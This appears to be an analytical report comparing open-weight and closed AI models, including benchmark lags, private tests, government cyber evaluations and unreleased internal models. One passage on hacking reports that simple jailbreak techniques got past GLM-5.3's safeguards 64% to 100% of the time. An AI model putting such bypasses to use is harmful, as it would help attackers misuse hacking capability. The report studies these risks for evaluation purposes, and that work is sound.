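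Some early evidence supports this. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens that Tunguz could classify as open or closed. But Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter misrepresents the whole market, because most people who use Claude probably don't go through it. In One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, Ethan Mollick describes open models as improving rapidly on a separate curve, typically 6 to 12 months behind, but adds that they don't always perform as well as their benchmarks suggest.

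One weakness of the argument is that closed labs sell small, cheap models too. In tests, people preferred GPT-5's answers to those of the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, according to Epoch AI. Lambert himself expects the best closed labs to make the most efficient models at any given price. Open models would then have to win on privacy, ownership and customisation, and it is unclear how many customers will pay for those. Customising a model also takes expertise that many companies lack. The price competition has not arrived either. In November Lambert wrote that computing capacity was so scarce that companies hosting open models faced little pressure on their margins, and that closed labs would win if this continued.

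The boundary between the two markets may also move. Programming is the main example of work for which people pay extra for the best model. If open models become good enough at it, Lambert thinks closed labs will have to find new kinds of valuable work or rely on customer relationships, habit and better products. Closed labs need to keep improving their best models to protect their revenue, so the boundary seems more likely to shift with each new generation than to stay fixed.

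Lambert's account is largely compatible with the prediction that open models will fall behind. It suggests that falling behind would do less damage than people fear, at least to businesses with routine tasks. It is much less reassuring for researchers who study how the most capable models work.

### Where the views part

The size of the lag is disputed. On Epoch AI's general index, it has averaged four months since January 2026. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by a founder of Artificial Analysis, gives a range of roughly three to nine months since mid-2023. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, listed in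 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. These estimates are fairly close, but they apply only to what the tests cover. The lag in ordinary work may be longer if developers of open models train more heavily for public tests, as Lambert believes they do to some extent.

People also disagree about whether releasing a strong model pays. The steady-lag view depends on a series of companies gaining from such releases. In March, Lambert could name only one with a strong reason, Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people build on open models. He called releasing the weights "business suicide" for a company that earns its money by selling access to the same model. But he also saw strong demand for Moonshot's and Z.ai's own coding subscriptions, even though anyone could run their models elsewhere. Most people apparently preferred a cheap service someone else had set up. Revenue-share licences might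 make releases more profitable, and in December he said it was crucial to find out whether they were working.

Nearly all the strongest open models come from China, so whether open models keep pace depends heavily on whether Chinese developers can afford to keep releasing them. Shared research keeps their costs down, but American export controls limit their access to chips, and Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Artzi says outsiders cannot tell how much the Chinese state supports these companies, which makes it hard to judge how long they could operate without profits.

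Whether open models depend on distillation matters because closed labs can restrict access to their best models. Lambert thinks distillation has become less important as reinforcement learning has grown. Epoch AI agrees that distillation cannot fully explain how developers with little computing power keep up, but still considers it the best of the explanations it examined.

What non-profit developers can build matters most if companies stop releasing their models. Epoch AI notes that Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens, although distillation was part of the process. This shows that non-profits can be very efficient at a modest size, but not that they could pay for a model near the frontier. Lambert says open models could win outright if training became at least a hundred times cheaper, or if developers could combine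 separately trained specialised models. Either would also bring frontier models closer to what non-profits can afford, but he regards such breakthroughs as closer to science fiction than to something anyone can forecast.

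## How far open models trail on public measures

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about two to 18 months. They are based on different tests and dates, and on different rules for when the lag starts and when an open model has caught up. These choices can change the estimate for a single model by more than a year.

### Counting back from a release

An open-weight model's lag is the number of days from when a closed model first scored at least as high on the same measure to when the open-weight model's weights came out.

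In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka did this for major releases from May 2024 to December 2026. He used scores from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time, unlike the company's Intelligence Index.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind at release. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

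The starting date matters when a company announces a model before it publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Raschka counts from the day people could download the model.

### Why the lag grows between releases

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model and still matched a closed model from 1 September. Its lag had grown to 93 days only because another 29 days had passed.

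The lag therefore grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and even then it may not fall. If the new model beats Kimi but scores no higher than Fable 5.1, the count still starts from 1 September. Few releases reduce the lag, because few set a new record for open models. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracked up to June 2026, only 23 beat every earlier open model.

Release-day figures show the lag at its lowest. If an open model is 64 days behind when it comes out and remains the best open model for another 60 days, its lag would grow from 64 to 124 days, with an average of 94. One person could report a lag of two months and another a lag of three from the same data.

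If Anthropic launches a stronger model tomorrow, the gap in points will widen at once, but the lag in days won't jump, because the launch doesn't change the date when a closed model first reached Kimi's level.

### Looking back and looking forward

DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released its first o1 models in September 2024. That gap can be read as the age of the closed performance R1 had just matched, or as the time the public had to wait for an open model as good as the first o1.

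Only the backward-looking lag can be measured for the present. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. The forward-looking lag is the time until an open model reaches that score, and none has yet. Leaving out unmatched models would make the forward-looking lag look too short, because the only recent closed models with a known wait are those that open developers matched quickly.

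The prediction that open models will fall behind is about the forward-looking lag. If every company stopped publishing strong weights tomorrow, the wait for an open equivalent of Fable 5.2 would immediately become indefinite, but the backward-looking lag would only rise from 93 days to 94. A small backward-looking lag today is therefore compatible with a bad outlook, because it reflects decisions companies made months ago more than the ones they are making now.

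### How Epoch AI combines different tests

To compare models over several years, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, these give the score to expect from a model on a benchmark:

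expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but scores rise faster with capability on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, than on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model at 150 should score 72% and 59%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well within a narrow range of capability, and WeirdML separates them less sharply over a wider range.

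Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores it has collected. It can compare two models that have no tests in common, as long as other models link their tests. If an old model took only easy tests and a new one took only hard tests, the scores of models in between that took both show how much harder the hard tests are. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

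*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capability rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though the calculation uses no release dates. With more data, Epoch AI found that the frontier gained 6 points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and has gained 14 points a year since.

Open models can go from a year behind to a few months behind without getting any closer in capability, because faster progress at the frontier shortens the lag in months. If the frontier gains 6 points a year, a gap of 8 points is a lag of 16 months. At 14 points a year, the same gap is a lag of about seven months.

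Epoch AI treats the index's scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this kind of reading. It compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130, because the size of each step depends on the statistical assumptions. This objection weakens estimates of the gap in points more than estimates of the lag in days, which require only that the index rank models in the right order.

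### Epoch AI's estimates since 2024

In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

A year later, the estimate was much smaller. In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated that open models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points (with an interval of 0 to 14), about the distance from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.

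Both estimates covered 2023 and most of 2024, so progress by open developers cannot explain all of the drop from a year to about three months. The 16 months for Llama is the time it took to match one closed model, GPT-4, after that model's release. The later figure is an average lag on a combined index, and it counts an open model as having caught up when the difference in scores is not statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 with a score of 125 against 126. Llama 3.1 405B counted as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

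The most recent general estimate dates from May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last day when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, as mentioned earlier, and the gap averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11).

The rule for "significantly better" favors open models. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and recalculated every score. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of these trials. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

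Kimi K2.6 illustrates the difference. Its score was 151.0 in the data Epoch AI used in September 2026. The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1 and was released 153 days before Kimi. But if Kimi's score is close enough to count as a match for Gemini's, the lag is counted from December, when GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini, and shrinks to 130 days.

The stricter rule is almost the same as Raschka's, so six months is the fairer number to compare with the Kimi and Ergo figures. It also fits the 8-point gap better, because at 14 points a year the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points.

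The rise from three months to four is not enough evidence that the lag has begun to grow. Four months is well inside the confidence interval of the earlier estimate, and Epoch AI changed its method, averaging over score levels the first time and over days the second. However, Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger than four months, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs do not always release their best models.

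By late November 2026, Epoch AI had published no newer estimate of the general lag, only estimates for particular skills, but its September scores allow a rough update. The best closed model in that data, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5 points and the best open one, Kimi K3, had 157.3, a gap of about five points compared with the spring average of eight. The first closed model to reach Kimi K3's level was GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, so by 1 September the lag on the strict rule was 180 days, or six months, which had hardly changed since the spring.

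The gap in points narrowed but the lag in time did not, partly because progress among the best closed models had slowed. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, and the best closed model at the end of August scored less than a point higher. Had the trend since 2024 continued, the top closed score would have been about 165 by then. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, too late to be included in the data.

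### How much one model's lag can move

Epoch AI's September scores also show how uncertain any single model's lag is. The table lists Raschka's release-day figures beside each open model's lag on the ECI, counted from the first closed model with an equal or higher score. The last column gives the lag if the open model's true score is at either end of its 90% interval. This range treats the closed models' scores as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

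| Open model | Lag on the Progress Index | Lag on the ECI | Lag across the model's ECI interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | 33 days | None to 497 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | 34 days | 34 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | 133 days, from its announcement | 84 to 217 days |

The range for Llama is wide because the best closed models' scores had barely risen for more than a year, and a small difference in score therefore corresponds to many months. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024. Llama's interval runs from 124.7 to 130.8, so it may have done no better than GPT-4, which was 16 months old, or it may have scored higher than any closed model had by then.

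R1 shows the opposite. Its lag looks precise because of the size of the frontier's jump from 136.6 with o1-mini to 142.7 with the full o1. The whole interval for R1's score falls inside that jump, so every score in it corresponds to the same day. The Progress Index gives a lag almost four times as long.

The model furthest behind was R1 on the Progress Index but Kimi K3 on the ECI, so a difference of a month or two between individual releases is poor evidence of a trend. Averages over many models or days are more reliable.

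### Longer tasks and newer tests

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model fails at it half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones.

The task length that closed models could manage was doubling every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is four-fifths of a doubling, so the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. When a closed model could manage 12-hour tasks, an open one could manage tasks of about seven hours. This agrees fairly well with the ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of task length, and in September the gap was about 5 points.

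Mozilla also found that task lengths were doubling every 3.9 months for open models, faster than for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and the projection has the same weakness as Dborin's straight-line projection of parity.

A single number for the lag also hides large differences between kinds of work, as Lambert has pointed out. In Mozilla's comparison from late summer, Kimi K3 came first in a public vote on code for websites and user interfaces. It scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. The model developers ran most of these tests themselves.

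Some of the largest gaps are on long documents. In a test reported by Mozilla, models had to retrieve several facts from a million-token text. The closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, while the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. People who review long contracts could therefore reasonably disagree with people who build websites about whether open models have caught up.

Cloutier and colleagues use different benchmarks for each of their three eras because they object to measuring every model with one set. School mathematics problems, for example, separated the models of 2023 but were too easy to test o1. In each era they gave the best result a score of 100 and gave the benchmarks equal weight in the average. At the start of the first era, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7, a gap of almost 36 points. At the start of the second, R1 was only 12 points behind o1.

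Their catch-up times, which roughly halved from one era to the next, are forward-looking lags, measured from the release of the closed model that opened an era until an open model passes it. The method works only once an open model has passed the closed one, and the result depends on which closed model is chosen as the starting point. The 4.8 months for the third era run from the release of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 came out at about the same time and did better on their tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the time still falls from the previous era's 8.5 months, but by less than a third.

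They chose Opus 4.5 because GPT-5.2's higher scores did not make it better to use, and because most experts date the start of the agent era to Opus 4.5. But if benchmark scores don't reliably show which closed model was better, they may not reliably show when an open model caught up either.

The ECI addresses part of the objection because old and new models don't have to take the same tests. But it assumes that one general ability explains most of the results. When labs develop a new kind of skill, the index reflects the advance only after suitable benchmarks exist and enough models have been tested on them. Treating eras separately avoids this problem, but then 12 points in one era can't be compared with 12 points in another.

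### Chinese and American open models

On 3 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo was the best American open model on the Progress Index, with a score of 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level on 9 June, so Ergo was 177 days behind. The leading Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, about three months less than Ergo. Without any Chinese models, open models would have lagged by six months that day instead of three, assuming Ergo had been just as good.

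The gap was wider earlier in the year. At the end of May, Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) described Nvidia's new model as the most intelligent American open-weight model. The model scored 48 on the Intelligence Index, well ahead of Google's Gemma 4 at 39 but behind the 54 the best Chinese open models had reached in April. Nemotron scores 143.1 on the ECI, a level a closed model first reached in March 2025, so it was about 14 months behind when it came out in June. Kimi K2.6 was then between six and seven months behind.

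These figures come from different indexes, so the improvement from 14 months to six is approximate, but it is probably too large for the change of index to explain all of it.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models, both open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That is twice the average lag it estimated for open models in October 2025, partly because Meta released some of the best open models in 2023 and 2024, when Chinese developers were further behind.

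### Is the lag a generation?

Epoch AI compares the gap between open and closed models in early 2026 to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which puts open models about one generation behind. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that step, longer than the lag under either of Epoch AI's rules. Other closed labs released models in between, so the frontier moved past GPT-5 before GPT-5.5 came out.

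The answer depends on which models are used to mark a generation. The table uses Epoch AI's September scores to calculate the size of each step between generations. It then compares each step with the gap between open and closed models, which averaged 8 points in early 2026 and was about 5 points on 1 September.

| Step that counts as a generation | Size and duration | Gap in early 2026 | Gap on 1 September |
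|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 2.2 points, 7 weeks | 3.7 generations | 2.4 generations |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 8.7 points, 8.5 months | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 23.8 points, 29 months | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the December figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Fable 5.1, one release behind Anthropic's leading model, Fable 5.2. Ergo was level with Fable 5, two releases behind.

The claim that open models trail by "a generation or more" is therefore true if a generation means the next flagship release, and roughly true for early 2026 if it means the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. It is false if a generation means a jump as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. People who remember that jump may think open models are much weaker than they appear on public measures.

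Another drawback of counting releases in a forecast is that companies choose when to release a model and what to call it. If closed labs release smaller updates more often, open models fall more generations behind even if their capabilities and their lag in months stay the same. A forecast in months that names a measure and defines what counts as catching up is much easier to check.

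## What private tests and unreleased models show

Most of the tests behind these estimates are public. A developer can train a model on tasks similar to those in a public test or choose the version that happens to score best on it, and the questions and answers may get into the training data by accident. All of this raises the score more than it improves the model at ordinary work. This is much harder with a private benchmark, whose questions outsiders cannot see. If developers of open models rely on such methods more than closed labs do, their models should be further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones.

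### Twice the lag on private benchmarks

Researchers who run WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, compared open and closed models in the first half of 2026 on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind closed models on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. On both, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it had grown since.

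The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and timed how long open models took to cross each one after a closed model had. R1, for example, crossed some of the thresholds that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed 130 days earlier. Each benchmark where this happened gave one measurement of 4.3 months, dated to R1's release. They collected about 110 measurements in all.

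This method gives longer lags than counting back from a new model's score, because an open model that makes a big jump also crosses thresholds that closed models passed long ago. For example, Kimi K2.5 produced one lag measurement of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, although the model was less than ten months behind the frontier. The lag of 8 to 10 months is therefore not directly comparable to Epoch AI's general estimates of four and six months. The difference between the lags on private and public benchmarks is more informative, since both lags come from the same method.

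Poor hosting could exaggerate that difference. People who run a private benchmark don't want to send their questions to the company whose model they are testing, so they often run Chinese open models through other hosts that promise not to store data. Some hosts run a model with small, hard-to-detect faults that lower its scores.

Testers also try fewer open models than closed ones. If nobody tests the first open model that could have crossed a threshold, the lag looks longer than it was. The researchers threw out measurements where they thought this had happened. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first judgement in each case, and the researchers sometimes overruled it, but only to restore a measurement. Testing more closed models also makes it more likely that one crosses a threshold early by chance.

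Some of the private benchmarks are not fully private, and this favours closed labs. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and testers have to send ARC-AGI questions to closed models through the labs' own interfaces. If this exposure raised closed models' scores, they crossed the thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lag of open models on these tests is overstated.

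A more basic problem is that the private benchmarks also differ from the public ones in what they test. The lag was largest in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so it is unclear whether secrecy or the type of task caused the larger lag. The early part of the trend is also less reliable, because some scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers themselves. However, the researchers suspect that the lag in real work is even longer than on private benchmarks, because developers prepare their models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, whether or not they have seen the questions. They describe this as speculation.

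### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, avoided the hosting problem when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on cloud processors itself and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a science test. It had also committed to its benchmarks in advance. CAISI (2026) found V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was level with models only two months old. The blogger yaroslavvb used the Intelligence Index to estimate a lag of 2.2 months, almost the same as the lag on DeepSeek's benchmarks.

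The table shows some of CAISI's results, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Public | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
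| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |

V4 was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public bug-fixing test and 34 points behind on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, had almost the same scores as V4 on both. On the hacking challenges, which are also public, V4 was 39 points behind GPT-5.5. DeepSeek may have trained V4 for the bug-fixing test, but a simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that the older public tests have become easy, so a weaker model does nearly as well as the best one. PortBench and the hacking challenges are still hard enough to separate them. If so, DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks would make V4 look close to the frontier even if nobody had trained on the questions.

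CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result for the next leading open model. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench to Opus 4.8's 61%, and was well behind even the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Cloutier and colleagues used public tests from the era of agents and also found that GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Public tests, especially recent ones, therefore don't always overstate how well open models perform.

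Independent testers can also underrate a model. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. A tester who didn't know about the prompt might have concluded that the model was further behind than it was.

### Amazon's held-out tasks

When Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026, it also published results on tasks drawn from its own businesses, from retail to chip design. Amazon (2026) says it kept these tasks out of Ergo's training data. On the software tasks (AI SWE), Ergo scored 65.4%, behind the current closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (80.8%) but ahead of the previous generation's GPT-5.5 (55.3%) and Opus 4.8 (40.8%).

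| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 44.9 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE (public, software) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public, software) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public, science) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 6.3 | 67.9 | 61.2 |

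The difficulty of a test seems to affect the gap between open and closed models at least as much as whether its questions are secret, as in CAISI's results. Both open models beat both current closed ones on DeepSWE, which is public, while closed models lead on AI SWE, which is private. Those two tests alone would suggest that public scores overstate open models' abilities, but closed models lead by even more on two other public tests, FrontierSWE v2 and Terminal-Bench Science, than they do on AI SWE.

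Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on DeepSWE, but Ergo wins on all three of Amazon's own sets of tasks. Amazon built Ergo, chose those tasks and decided which results to publish. Either Kimi's public score overstates its ability, or tasks from Amazon's businesses suit a model that Amazon built for such work. The closed models' lead is more credible because Amazon had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. Amazon's Peter DeSantis said that Ergo was close to, but "not quite as good as the latest generation of closed-weight models" (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*).

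Amazon didn't convert its scores into months, but they imply a rough upper limit on Ergo's lag behind closed models. GPT-5.5 came out in April and scored ten points lower than Ergo. Unless Amazon left out an older closed model that did better, closed models first reached Ergo's level less than eight months before Ergo's release. That is consistent with the 175 days Raschka calculated from public tests.

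Open models did worse in another private test. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles, with one attempt at each and no human help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even with those. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate a lag.

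### How far behind open models are at hacking

Governments want to know how soon dangerous hacking skills will spread, so they have tested open models more thoroughly for these skills than for most others. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute compared the release dates of open models with those of closed models that performed about as well. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

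The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few ranges. A model may also get stuck because it cannot sustain a long task, even if it has the necessary hacking skills.

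Later in July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The testers also used ExploitBench, in which models try to attack known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best closed models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

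These results are compatible with a lag of a few months, because closed models improved suddenly in April. AISI said the improvements in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest it had seen, and Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking skill. In July, AISI estimated that open models had matched the closed models of February, but it could not determine from this how long they would take to match those of April.

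In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that Z.ai's new model could already build complete, working exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others also found GLM-5.3 very capable. In October, Epoch AI showed that it could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

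GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had scored 162 and 165 in April. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) derives its estimate of the lag from these scores. They suggest that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up with Mythos Preview, although Lambert thought it had "by all measures". The difference is small, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The best closed models had meanwhile reached 171.

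The newest government result comes from three cyber ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 8 December 2026) compares an open model whose weights were released in November with a closed model from June, a gap of about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

Open models may lag closed ones by less for people who want to misuse them. CAISI and AISI test American models with some safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers cannot switch them off. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. An attacker may therefore get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a closed model that scores higher.

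### Why some gaps widen while others narrow

The 17-benchmark comparison shows the lag growing since January 2025, while AISI's estimates show it shrinking since that year. They differ partly because of where each series starts. The 17-benchmark series starts with R1, which brought open models unusually close to the frontier in mathematics and reasoning, so the lag was likely to grow afterwards. AISI found no similarly small lag in hacking, where the open models of early and mid-2025 were six to ten months behind.

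Dborin's comparison of benchmarks showed that open developers have also caught up faster in coding than in most other skills. Hacking depends heavily on reading and writing code, so progress in coding has probably improved open models' hacking too.

Estimates also differ in the end date they use. AISI measures the time between two models' releases. Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been available for some time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would delay the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen safety controls. If Z.ai kept to that plan, the weights came out four to five months after the April models, which is within AISI's range. Epoch AI's longer estimate is therefore not evidence that the lag in hacking grew between July and October.

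The new closed models of autumn 2026 increased open models' gap in points much more than their lag in time. On Epoch AI's general index, the best closed score rose from 162.5 on 1 September to 169 by 23 October, according to Mantell and Stewart. If Kimi K3's score of 157.3 was still the best for an open model, the gap had more than doubled, from about five points to about 12, while the lag had grown by only 52 days. A customer choosing between models that autumn would have noticed the wider gap, but for a forecast, how long open models take to close it matters more, as they did after the April jump in hacking.

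The best evidence for a longer general lag comes from the first half of 2026, when CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind and GLM-5.2 six. Two models are too few to show a trend, but both estimates are above Epoch AI's four-month average for the same period, and the GLM-5.2 estimate matches the six months Epoch AI found under its stricter rule. Six to eight months seems a fair estimate of the general lag at that time. Neither the 17-benchmark comparison nor CAISI's general tests cover Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was only 64 days behind on the Progress Index at release, but in Amazon's results it was far behind the best closed models on AI SWE and on hard public tests such as FrontierSWE v2.

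### Models that companies keep to themselves

These lags start when a company sells a closed model or gives it to selected partners. The company finished training the model earlier, and may have stronger ones that it never sells. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models "far more powerful" than those they have released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and that some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

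These people were well placed to know, but they remain anonymous, and the story gives no measurement of the lead. The most concrete public evidence is in mathematics. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. These results show that the internal models are very capable, but estimating their lead in months would require knowing what the released models could do with the same computing power and expert help.

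Mythos Preview is easier to measure because Anthropic let others test it while withholding it from the public. In CAISI's July tests, it scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8. It was only two points ahead of GPT-5.5 on PortBench and about five points behind it on the hacking challenges. GPT-5.5 came out the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So a withheld model can be far ahead of released models in one skill and about level with them in others. The internal models of late 2026 may lead in more areas, since Axios's sources describe rapid advances in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research.

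If a closed model's release date is known, a simple sum shows how much the time before it adds to the lag:

time between finishing dates = measured lag + closed lab's holding period − open developer's holding period

Suppose a closed lab finishes a model on 1 January and starts selling it on 1 April. An open developer finishes an equally good model in mid-August and publishes the weights on 1 September. The measured lag between releases is five months, but the open developer finished 7.5 months later (5 + 3 − 0.5), because the closed lab held its model for three months and the open developer held its own for half a month.

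Public dates show part of how long companies held some models before release. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and released it to the public 13 days later, on 13 October. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Like Z.ai's two-week delay, these intervals start when outsiders first heard of the model or could use it. The full holding periods must be longer because they also include the time between the end of training and that date.

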